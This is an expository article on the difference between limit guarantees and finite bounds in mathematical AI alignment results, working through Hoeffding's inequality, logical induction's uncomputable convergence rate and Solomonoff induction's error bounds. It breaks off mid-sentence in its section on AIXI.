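# Asymptotic guarantees and finite bounds in alignment theorems

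## Limit guarantees, rates and constants

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend them to have. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers define an idealised agent, or a procedure for training or overseeing one, and prove theorems about how it behaves. Some of these theorems are limit guarantees, also called asymptotic guarantees. A limit guarantee establishes that a property holds eventually, or as some resource such as time or data grows without limit, but doesn't specify when. Other theorems are finite bounds, which limit an error or loss after a stated amount of time, data or computation.

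Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, have limit guarantees. Theorems about regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in a reference class, usually give finite bounds, though often with constants that nobody has worked out. The choice between the two kinds of guarantee matters in practice for AI theorem provers, which search for proofs, because whoever writes a conjecture for such a system has to decide which kind to ask for.

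### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability p that nobody knows. Someone tosses it n times and records the fraction of heads, f(n). By the law of large numbers, f(n) converges to p with probability one. Written out, convergence means:

For every error ε > 0 there is a time N such that, for every n ≥ N, the distance between f(n) and p is less than ε.

The order of the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") determines what the sentence means. The error comes first, so N may depend on it. If N came first ("there is a time N such that for every error ε…"), the sentence would claim that the fraction of heads equals p exactly from toss N onwards, which is false. N may also depend on the particular run of tosses. A fair coin can open with a million heads, and in that run N lies far beyond the millionth toss. Such an N exists for every run, except for a set of runs with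 total probability zero, but no single N works for all of them. The law of large numbers is therefore compatible with any fraction of heads after any given number of tosses.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, fills the gap. For independent tosses, the probability that f(n) is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Require this to be no larger than some δ, solve for n, and the result is

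n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of one in a million, the numerator is about 14.5 and the denominator 0.0002, so about 72,500 tosses suffice. Making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many tosses, while making the failure probability a thousand times smaller increases the number by less than half. To give a finite number of tosses, the theorem has to allow a small probability, at most δ, that the estimate is wrong.

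The figure of 72,500 applies only to a single moment. A rate of convergence, in the strict sense, is a function that gives how long it takes to get within a given error of the limit and stay there. For the coin, we can get one by adding up Hoeffding's failure probabilities for all later tosses. The sum is a geometric series, which drops below one in a million at about toss 115,000.

The number of tosses required also depends on the proof. For a fair coin, the normal approximation puts the true requirement near 60,000 tosses, so Hoeffding's inequality overestimates it by about a fifth. Chebyshev's inequality, which is cruder, gives 2.5 billion for the same ε and δ. Both inequalities are correct, but only Hoeffding's gives a practical number of tosses.

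A finite bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. After 100 tosses, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 196 percent on the probability of an error of 0.01 or more. For an error of this size, the bound stays vacuous until about toss 3,470.

### Pointwise, uniform, computable, explicit

A guarantee is uniform if a single waiting time works for all cases, and pointwise if the waiting time may depend on the case. Hoeffding's inequality is uniform over coins because p, the probability of heads, does not appear in the formula. Many convergence theorems have no uniform version. For example, a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases must converge, but *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces* (2025) points out that such sequences can converge arbitrarily slowly, so no rate covers them all. A sequence that is 0 for its first k terms and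 1 ever after converges for every k, but an observer who has seen a billion zeros cannot tell whether the jump is still to come. *Metastable convergence theorems* (2011) uses this kind of sequence to explain why one cannot in general compute a rate of convergence from the sequence itself.

Knowing the complete rule behind a sequence does not always help either. Ernst Specker built the first example in 1949. In a version that uses computer programs, all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a(n) is the sum of 2^(−i) over every program i among the first n that halts within n steps. Running the first n programs for n steps each gives a(n). The sequence never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit. Suppose some program could calculate its rate of convergence. Then for any i, we could calculate an n, at least as large as i, for which a(n) is less than 2^(−i) below the limit. If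 program i has not halted within n steps, it never will, because halting later would add 2^(−i) to the sum and push it past the limit. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. So for every error there is a time after which the sequence stays within that error of its limit, but no program can calculate that time for every error.

The same obstacle occurs outside purpose-built sequences of this sort. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) describes a random process for which a computable rate would again solve the halting problem. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) studies long-run averages of a quantity in a system that moves by a fixed rule, and gives a computable system whose averages converge with no computable rate. If the system is also ergodic, meaning roughly that it does not split into regions that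 never mix, a computable rate exists. An added assumption about the environment can therefore restore a computable rate.

A computable rate may still be useless if its constants are unknown. Suppose a theorem states only that C·ln(2/δ)/ε² tosses suffice for some constant C. This bound is uniform and depends on ε and δ in the right way. It is also computable, since some program calculates it whatever C is, but nobody can identify that program until someone finds C. The theorem would still be true if the smallest C that worked were 10^90. Hoeffding's theorem gives C = 1/2, so anyone can evaluate its bound.

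### How many errors, but not when

Some theorems limit the total number of errors but not when they occur. In a simple example, 1,024 forecasters each answer one yes-or-no question a day, and at least one of them is never wrong. A learner doesn't know which one that is, so it follows the majority of the forecasters who have not yet been wrong. Each time the learner errs, at least half of those forecasters have also erred and are dropped. After ten errors, only a forecaster who is never wrong can remain, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the forecasting continues.

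This mistake bound of ten is very low, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. On a day when all the remaining forecasters agree, the learner gets no information about which of them to trust, and there may be millions of such days in a row. The tenth mistake can therefore come on day ten or day ten million, and a long run without mistakes is no evidence that there will be no more.

Even the total number of mistakes can be hard to predict. Littlestone's dimension is the standard tool for bounding that number when some rule in the learner's class gives all the right answers. Spelda and Stritecky ask whether one could use it to predict how often a language model will respond wrongly to safety-sensitive requests, without full access to the safe responses. They think this is unlikely, because other researchers have proved that Littlestone's dimension is hard even to approximate.

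Analysts make the same distinction for sequences. *Oscillation and the mean ergodic theorem for uniformly convex Banach spaces* (2012) distinguishes a bound on the rate of convergence from a bound on the number of fluctuations, meaning moves of size ε or more. The first bound always gives the second, but the converse can fail. For example, a sequence between 0 and 1 that never decreases can make at most a hundred moves of size 0.01 or more, but those moves can come arbitrarily late, so no single rate of convergence holds for all such sequences.

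Where no uniform rate exists, there is often a weaker uniform bound, which logicians call a rate of metastability. It guarantees a stretch of stability, but not that the stability will last. Suppose time is divided into windows from step 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. A never-decreasing sequence between 0 and 1 cannot rise by 0.01 or more in each of the first 101 windows, because its total rise would exceed 1. It therefore rises by less than 0.01 in at least one of them, and that window begins no later than step 2^100. This bound is finite, explicit and the same for all such sequences, but it is about 10^30 steps and does not identify which window is stable.

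### Big-O notation and galactic algorithms

In computer science, the time or memory an algorithm uses on inputs of size n is O(g(n)), read "big-O of g(n)", if there are numbers C and n₀ such that the amount used is at most C·g(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. The notation gives g but omits C and n₀.

Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes O(n²) steps, because every digit of one is multiplied by every digit of the other. Joris van der Hoeven told CNRS News that multiplying two billion-digit numbers this way takes 10^18 steps, or nearly 32 years on an ordinary computer. ScienceAlert's *Mathematicians Have Discovered an Entirely New Way to Multiply Large Numbers* gives a time of months for the same task. The two figures could both be right. A machine that multiplies blocks of twelve digits in one operation needs 144 times fewer steps, which reduces 32 years to just under three months, but the number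 of steps still grows as n².

In that case the constant made a difference of a factor of about a hundred, but it can matter far more. Suppose one algorithm takes 10^100·n steps and another takes 2^(n/1000). By the usual classification, the first is efficient because it is linear, and the second is intractable because it is exponential. Yet at n = 50,000 the exponential algorithm needs about 10^15 steps, or two weeks at a billion steps a second, while the linear one needs 5·10^104. The linear algorithm becomes faster only near n = 350,000, where both need more than 10^105 steps, so the exponential algorithm is faster at every input size where either could be run in practice.

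The usual defence of asymptotic analysis is that such examples are artificial, and that the algorithms people naturally come up with tend to have modest constants. Multiplication supports this over a long range, since each asymptotically faster method becomes the fastest in practice at sizes that people use. According to thresholds that Yves Gallot supplied for Caldwell's *FAQ*, the school method is fastest up to about 100 digits, and Karatsuba's method, which grows as about n^1.58, is fastest from there to 1,000. Beyond that, methods built on the fast Fourier transform, which grow more slowly still, are fastest.

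Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the name "galactic algorithms" for algorithms that are faster than their alternatives only on inputs too large to occur on Earth. In *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed a 1971 conjecture with a method that multiplies n-bit numbers in O(n log n) operations. ScienceAlert reports that they had no idea how large the numbers must be before the method is faster than existing ones; one example in their paper has about 2·10^38 digits. For comparison, John Cook (2019) estimated in *How fast can you multiply really big numbers?* that a billion dollars' worth of computer memory would hold about 2^57 bits, or about 4·10^16 digits.

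The result is still valuable because, as Communications of the ACM noted, it also determines how the computation needed for square roots and reciprocals grows. Galactic methods also sometimes become practical. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes in 1960, when decoding them was impractical on the available hardware, and many applications now use them.

AI systems have begun to add to the stock. In October 2026 OpenAI published manuscripts by an internal model that claim a faster method for integers and one for matrices, with growth of about n^2.25 where the previous record was about n^2.37. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reproduces an AI-made summary in which neither result is yet practical. A later OpenAI manuscript, which the Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) describes, claims the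 matching lower bound, and this one has its constant written out: at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices of 1,000 rows that is 2.8 million operations. The exponent on its own gives no count for any particular matrix. (When the report appeared, nobody had announced an independent review, and the machine-checked proof covered only a narrower case, without division.)

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2019) objects to the whole practice, arguing that asymptotic models make no prediction about the running time of actual code. He cannot use the O(n log n) paper to work out how long his laptop will need to multiply 1,024-byte integers. He is right about the theorem itself. An observed regularity about constants links the theorem to running times on a laptop, and the evidence for that regularity comes from algorithms that people have written and timed. Many of the ideal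 agents in alignment theory have never run, and some could not run on any computer, so there is no such evidence that the regularity holds for them.

### What changes when the theorem is about safety

A bad constant makes a multiplication algorithm slow, but the user can go back to the old method. People use an AI system for a finite period, and its early errors matter. A system that makes one decision a second for ten years makes about 315 million decisions, and a limit guarantee would still hold if every one of them were wrong. A bound of ten mistakes is better, unless one of the ten is irreversible.

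In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post about agents that learn what people value, one participant asks whether there is anything stronger than asymptotic safety to aim for. The coin example suggests that there is, since its limit guarantee has a finite counterpart that is practical to use. Specker's sequence is a reason for doubt, and a vacuous bound is no safer to rely on than a limit. It remains open which kind of guarantee an alignment theorem should have.

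## Logical induction: convergence with no computable rate

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

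*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and to improve them over time, that does not make this demand. The researchers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, call any reasoner that meets their standard a logical inductor. They derive many desirable properties from that one standard, but say the properties hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds. One of the most basic properties is that the probabilities of provable sentences converge to 1, and they prove that no program can calculate how long this will take.

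### Sentences as shares, probabilities as prices

Logical induction can be pictured as a market that opens once a day and trades in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The reasoner sets the prices and must fill every order at those prices. Its prices on day n represent its beliefs on that day.

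A "deductive process", a program that publishes theorems, runs alongside the market. In the paper's standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Many theorems have only very long proofs, so the process takes a long time to publish them, and a good reasoner should assign them sensible prices well before it does.

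The reasoner plays against traders. A trader is a program that receives the day number n and outputs a strategy, which is a rule for placing orders based on the prices through day n. Suppose the market offers "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader that can do basic arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as somewhat uncertain might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47.

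Traders must be efficiently computable, which here means that the number of steps they take on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. Their orders must also be continuous in the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. Continuity is needed because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would win at every price, so the reasoner could not set a safe one. A continuous trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

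Judging whether a trader is winning requires valuing shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The paper values them in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of true and false that respects the logical connectives and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader *exploits* the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader never stands to lose more than t/2 dollars, and by any later day n it is n/2 dollars ahead in every plausible world, so it exploits the market.

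The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the reasoner's market. A trader exploits the market only if its winnings are unlimited, so one that wins a billion dollars and then stops has not exploited it.

### Why prices converge

Suppose the price of some sentence never settles. Then for some p and ε > 0, the price is below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. For example, if p is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the price keeps going below 40 cents and above 60. Consider a trader with those two thresholds written into its program. It buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, sells it when the price is above 60, and repeats. It does not need to predict when the next swing will come. It never holds more than one share, so it risks less than a dollar, and it earns at least 20 cents a round. Its profits would therefore grow without limit,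 which the criterion rules out, so the price must converge.

Sharp thresholds break the continuity rule, so the full proof uses gradual ones. The trader starts buying when the price falls to 45 cents and has bought its whole share by 40. It sells in the same way as the price rises from 55 to 60. This lowers its guaranteed profit per round from 2ε (20 cents) to ε (10 cents).

Arguments with similar traders establish the other properties. The limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities, in which theorems have probability 1 and contradictions 0. *Logical Induction* notes that it is easy to get theorems to probability 1 in the limit, because a program could price every sentence at zero and raise it to $1 when a proof turned up. Those prices would not be consistent, though, because a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted would stay at zero, and so would its negation. The paper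 puts the most emphasis on a property it calls timely learning. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and let the nth sentence state that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Each sentence can be proved by running the program on that input, but the run may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor still prices the nth sentence close to $1 on day n, for all n from some point N onwards. The same holds for any list of theorems that a program can generate efficiently. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

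"Timely" describes how far ahead of the proofs the prices are once the inductor has learned the pattern, not how soon the inductor learns it. The theorem gives no value for N, and N may differ between patterns, so the guarantee is pointwise in the previous section's sense.

### The algorithm

The paper also shows that logical inductors exist, by building one from three subroutines.

*MarketMaker* takes a single trader's strategy for the day and finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the trader would buy at the current prices (counting sales as negative), then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the trader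 buys already costs $1 and any sentence it sells already costs nothing, so it cannot profit from either. These exact prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every possible world. These daily limits add up to $1, so the trader never makes more than a dollar in total.

*Budgeter* takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could push its losses above b in some plausible world. It doesn't change the orders of a trader whose losses would always have stayed below b.

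*TradingFirm* combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It works from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. The kth trader on the list enters on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. TradingFirm runs a version of that trader with each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each version the weight 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the combined losses of all the versions to $2. If any one trader could win without limit, the firm would too, because its share of that trader's winnings would also be unlimited, while its losses could not exceed $2.

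Each day TradingFirm produces an order, and MarketMaker sets prices that limit the order's gains. Because the firm cannot make unlimited profits, no trader on the list can either. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.

A "day" in this construction is a step of the algorithm and may take any amount of real time. To test one candidate price list, MarketMaker checks every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's order. A hundred sentences have 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and MarketMaker may have to reject many lists before one passes. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, which they leave open. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

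### No program can calculate the waiting time

The price a logical inductor assigns to each provable sentence converges to $1, so for every ε > 0 there is a day after which that price stays above 1 − ε. Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* shows that no program can compute such a day from the sentence and ε. This holds for every logical inductor, provided the underlying theory can represent all computable functions, as Peano arithmetic can.

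The proof has the same structure as the argument about Specker's sequence in the previous section. Suppose there were a program f such that, if φ is provable, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). We assume nothing about f's output for unprovable sentences. Now take any sentence φ and run two searches in parallel.

- The proof search goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds one of φ.
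- The price search goes through all pairs of whole numbers b and n, and stops if it finds a day n, later than f(φ, 1/b), on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, the proof search will eventually stop. The price search never will, because f guarantees that no such day exists.

If φ is not provable, the proof search runs forever. The argument then needs the paper's non-dogmatism theorem, by which the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is strictly below $1. Otherwise a trader could sell the sentence at prices ever closer to $1, risking less and less on each sale, while a world in which the sentence is false stayed plausible forever. So there is some b for which the price is below 1 − 1/b on all sufficiently late days. Some of those days are later than f(φ, 1/b), so the price search stops.

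Exactly one of the searches stops, and we can decide whether φ is provable by seeing which one. No program can decide this for every sentence of such a theory, so f cannot exist.

Even a waiting time for one fixed tolerance is uncomputable. Suppose a program gave, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 75 cents. For any sentence φ, the limiting prices of φ and its negation add up to $1, so at least one of them has a limit of 50 cents or less. Its price will eventually be below 75 cents on a day when the price of a provable sentence would have to be higher, so it is not provable. By watching both prices, the program could therefore identify, for every φ, either φ or its negation as having no proof. By a classical result about theories of this strength, no program can do this.

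Both arguments use only three properties of the reasoner. A program can calculate its prices, the prices of provable sentences tend to 1, and the limiting prices of the other sentences behave sensibly. Neither argument depends on traders or markets, so any computable reasoner with these properties has the same limitation, and neither a better algorithm nor faster hardware would remove it. Avoiding it requires giving up one of the properties or reasoning about a weaker theory. For example, a program can decide which sentences are provable in the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, so neither argument applies to that theory.

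### A logical inductor can start with any amount of nonsense

Theorem 4.6.1 (closure under finite perturbations) concerns the criterion as a whole, whereas the proposition concerns waiting times for individual sentences. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. The paper's example is a logical inductor with every price on the 23rd day set to zero, which is still a logical inductor. The same is true if the prices on the first 10^100 days are set to zero.

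To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered market. We can write the altered prices into its program as a table, so that it places the same orders in the original market as it would have placed in the altered one. Once the two markets agree permanently, it makes the same trades at the same prices in both. Its winnings in the two markets therefore differ only because of the earlier days, and that difference is bounded. Since its winnings in the altered market are unbounded, they are also unbounded in the original, so the modified trader exploits the original market too.

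The fact that an algorithm is a logical inductor therefore implies nothing about its prices on a particular day. The same limit applies to every property that the paper derives from the criterion alone, including timely learning and calibration. Any more definite result has to come from analyzing the specific algorithm.

### How much a trader can win

Some finite numbers for the paper's own algorithm can be worked out from two of Garrabrant and colleagues' lemmas, 5.1.3 (on MarketMaker) and 5.3.3 (on TradingFirm). The bounds and figures below come from that calculation and are not in the paper.

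Let G be the amount that trader k, running with budget b, has gained by some day in some plausible world. TradingFirm's total gain is 2^(−k−b)·G plus the weighted gains of all the other versions of all the traders. MarketMaker keeps the total below $1. The others cannot lose more than $2 between them, because a version with budget b′ loses at most b′ and the sum of b′·2^(−k′−b′) over all k′ and b′ is 2. Hence

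2^(−k−b)·G − 2 < 1, which gives G < 3·2^(k+b).

This result applies to the trader from the convergence proof, which earns at least ε each time the price swings from below p − ε to above p + ε. The trader always risks less than a dollar, so a budget of b = 1 is enough. The price can therefore make fewer than 3·2^(k+1)/ε such swings from day k onwards, where k is the trader's position. For p = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the limit is 61,440 swings from below 40 cents to above 60 cents. For k = 1,000, it is about 6.4·10^302.

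This is a bound on the number of fluctuations, which the previous section distinguished from a rate of convergence. A program can calculate the bound by writing out the trader for a given sentence, p and ε and looking up its position on the list. The bound also yields a rate of metastability. But by Proposition 5.5.1, no program can calculate when the last fluctuation will end.

Much of the size of the figure for k = 1,000 comes from choices made for convenience. The number k is a position on a list. There are about 2^L programs of L bits, so on a list ordered by length, a program of L bits has a position near 2^L. The weight 2^(−k) then shrinks doubly exponentially with the length of the program, far faster than necessary. The construction works equally well with the weight 1/(k(k+1)), since these weights also add up to 1. The bound on the gain becomes 3·2^b·k(k+1), and for k = 1,000 the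 number of swings falls from 6.4·10^302 to about 60 million.

A trader that reinvests its gains does better still. The one in the convergence proof buys one share at a time, however much money it has. Suppose instead that a trader starts with one dollar, on day k or later, and puts all its money into every purchase. It buys below 45 cents and sells above 55, so each full swing multiplies its money by at least 55/45, or about 1.22. It needs a budget of $2, because it can lose its entire dollar and Budgeter shuts down a trader that has lost its whole budget. Its gains must stay below 3·2^(k+2), so even with the paper's original weights and k = 1,000, fewer than 3,500 swings can occur after the trader starts. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the limit is about 80.

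| Bound on swings from below 40 cents to above 60, for k = 1,000 | Paper's weights, 2^(−k) | Weights 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys one share at a time | about 6.4·10^302 | about 60 million |
| Trader reinvests everything | under 3,500 | about 80 |

(The reinvesting trader is a different program from the simple one, so on any actual list it would have its own k.)

This still leaves the delay before trader k enters. A 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, has a position near 10^301. With the better weights and full reinvestment, the bound on swings for a trader of that length is only about 7,000, but TradingFirm doesn't admit the trader until about day 10^301, and the bound doesn't cover anything before then. Traders could enter sooner if the firm admitted, for example, all programs of up to n bits on day n. The 1,000-bit trader would then enter on day 1,000, but the firm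 would have to run some 10^301 programs that day. The paper predicts a trade-off of this kind between running time and speed of convergence, and leaves the details as an open problem.

A limit on the trader's winnings gives a weaker result for timely learning than for swings. The trader in that proof buys the nth theorem if its price on day n is below 1 − ε, then waits for the deductive process to publish the proof before buying again. Limiting its winnings therefore limits how many theorems it buys, but not how many are badly priced. In the paper's example, the proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. If the trader buys the 20th theorem, its money is locked up until about day 10^19, and the reasoner could misprice every theorem in between without losing more money to this trader. The authors note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one would profit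 faster. But bounding the number of mispriced days would require a trader that does not have to wait for each proof, and the simple argument does not provide one.

### The dispute over the paper

Alignment researchers have publicly debated whether results like these should encourage anyone seeking a practical method. Critics accept the theorems but question what they are evidence for.

One objection starts from complexity theory. An algorithm that takes about n^12 steps is useless as it stands, but it is encouraging because problems with polynomial algorithms often turn out to have fast ones, as the previous section described for multiplication. An exponential algorithm gives no such encouragement if the problem is known to have no polynomial algorithm. The critic considers logical induction worse still, because its waiting time is uncomputable. Even with unlimited patience and hardware,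 nobody could run a logical inductor long enough to know that its probabilities were close to their final values. The objection also applies to properties that are supposed to hold earlier, such as timely learning, because they too hold only "eventually".

Another critic directs the complaint at the criterion, which depends only on whether a trader can win without limit, not on how fast the reasoner stops the winning. If the algorithm were altered to stop admitting new traders after some unimaginably large number of them, it would no longer satisfy the criterion, and the theorems that depend on having every trader on the list would fail. Yet nobody would ever see a different price. The critic compares Newton's method for finding a root of an equation with trying all the rational numbers in an arbitrary order and keeping the best so far. Both converge, so whatever makes Newton's method good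 must be something other than convergence. On this view, any practical merit in the algorithm would come from a good ordering of the traders, which the criterion does not specify.

Defenders answer that the paper is an existence proof. Much of theoretical computer science and statistics is asymptotic, and nobody proposed running this algorithm. It was not obvious that one computable procedure could have all these properties together, unlike the fact that one can find a root by trying every rational number. A first proof of a weak property is often a step towards a stronger one. One defender cites neural networks as a case where theory and practice met late. Learning theory shows that the best-fitting network will predict well given enough data, but finding that network is intractable in general. Engineers instead use gradient descent, which works for reasons that nobody has fully explained.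 There might be similarly efficient algorithms related to logical induction.

That hope is reasonable, but the neural network case gives it only limited support. People had already trained neural networks and seen them work, so there was a practical success for theory to explain. The defence includes no comparable success for logical inductors.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that critics should not expect a uniform waiting time, meaning a day after which no trader can make more than, say, 1 percent. Traders can have facts written into their programs. If exactly one of a thousand sentences is true, and only an enormous calculation could tell them apart, a sensible reasoner prices each at about a tenth of a cent. One of the possible traders happens to have the right answer in its program, and it multiplies its money by a thousand. New puzzles of this kind keep arising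 however long the reasoner runs, so no such day exists. This trader's success doesn't mean that the reasoner did anything wrong. Ordinary statistics has a similar limit. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late date, no method can tell them apart before then.

One defender proposes asking for a cap on each trader's total winnings that depends only on the trader. The paper's algorithm has such a cap, the bound 3·2^(k+b) above. It is a mistake bound in the sense of the previous section, and it grows as the trader's initial weight shrinks, much as Solomonoff's error bound for predicting sequences depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This partly answers the critic who wanted more than convergence, because the cap depends on the ordering and the weights, and the calculation above shows how much a better choice of these can help. The cap doesn't help someone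 who has to act on one particular price today, because even if it allows only 80 swings, all 80 could still be to come.

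## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: constants that depend on the prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence that a computer could generate, and in 1978 he proved a finite bound on its total error. This bound resembles the later cap on a trader's winnings in logical induction, and its constant is the length of a program that generates the sequence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers these results good enough to call the prediction problem solved, setting aside the computation required. Hutter also extended the method from predicting to acting, with an idealised agent called AIXI, which has no comparable bound on lost reward. An unlucky prior can distort AIXI's behaviour for as long as it runs.

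### A weight for every program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as one that contains the whole list. For a random source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of μ's outputs.

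The machine has to know where a program ends, so no valid program may be the beginning of another. It follows that if each program of length L gets the number 2^(−L), these numbers add up to at most 1, and they can serve as prior probabilities. The universal prior gives every computable source ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The predictor ξ averages all the sources with these weights:

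ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that the output of ν begins with x. To get the probability that the next bit is a 1, divide ξ of the past followed by a 1 by ξ of the past alone. Solomonoff's own version is nearly the same. He fed the machine coin tosses as its program and took ξ(x) to be the probability that the output begins with x.

### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose the bits come from a source μ that the predictor does not know. The sum that defines ξ(x) includes the term 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x), and no term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least that large. Rearranged, this gives

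ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ)·ln 2

for every x, however long. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per bit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities for that bit. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least 2(p − q)², where p is the true probability of a 1 and q the predicted one. Adding up all the bits gives Solomonoff's bound:

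the expected total of (p − q)², over all time, is at most K(μ)·ln 2 / 2.

(The coin-toss version of the prior adds a constant, which Hutter leaves unspecified.)

For a source whose shortest program is one million bits (125 kilobytes) long, the expected total squared error is at most about 347,000. Each step on which the prediction is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 35 million.

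If the sequence is deterministic, the argument that limited the learner with 1,024 forecasters to ten mistakes gives a simpler bound. A predictor that always guesses the bit more probable under ξ makes at most K mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the probability ξ assigns to the sequence so far, and that probability never falls below 2^(−K).

Hutter also gives a bound for losses between 0 and 1 per step. If a predictor that knew μ would lose L in total, then the universal predictor's expected extra loss is at most

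2·ln 2·K(μ) + 2·√(L·ln 2·K(μ)).

If even a predictor that knows the million-bit source guesses wrong a tenth of the time, it makes 100 million errors over a billion guesses, and the universal predictor is expected to make at most about 18 million more. Over the first million guesses, however, the bound on these extra errors exceeds a million, so it is vacuous. It becomes informative only once the sequence is considerably longer than the program that generates it.

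### What the bound leaves open

No program can compute K. Running programs and noting which ones print x gives upper bounds on K(x), but a shorter program that is still running might later print x. An upper bound on K(μ) is still enough, so anyone with a million-bit program for the source can use a million in place of K(μ). But people need a universal predictor precisely when they don't have such a program, and then they have no number to use.

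K also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator. This bound, called the invariance theorem, uses the same constant for all strings, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, one universal machine copies the first 315 million bits of its program straight to the output and takes the rest of the output from an ordinary universal machine. It can still print every computable sequence. But when its program is generated by coin tosses, its first 315 million output bits are random too, so a predictor based on it gives each of those bits a probability of 50 percent regardless of the bits it has already seen. At one prediction a second, this would continue for about ten years. Solomonoff's theorem still holds for this predictor, because every program on the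 machine is at least 315 million bits long, which makes K larger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point more generally. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the predictor's lifetime, the bound guarantees nothing within that lifetime.

Solomonoff's bound, like the mistake bounds in earlier sections, does not limit when the errors occur. A program of a few hundred bits can print zeros up to step 10^(10^100) and ones from then on. The predictor will make few errors on this sequence, but it will probably make at least one at the switch.

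Solomonoff induction has no computable rate of convergence, even on an endless sequence of zeros. Suppose a program could calculate, for each k, a time r(k) after which the predicted probability of a 1 always stays below 2^(−k). Since k takes only about log k + 2·log log k bits to write down, adding k to that program would give a short program that prints zeros up to step r(k) and then a 1. The weight of this new program in the prior shrinks only slightly faster than 1/k, so for large k the predictor would have to give that 1 a probability far above 2^(−k), which contradicts the assumption. The total error therefore has a finite bound with a simple formula, but the time after which the error stays small is uncomputable.

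### AIXI and the loss of the bound

AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action from the history so far. AIXI considers every program q that could be the environment and is consistent with its history, gives it the weight 2^(−length of q), and takes the action that begins the policy with the largest value of

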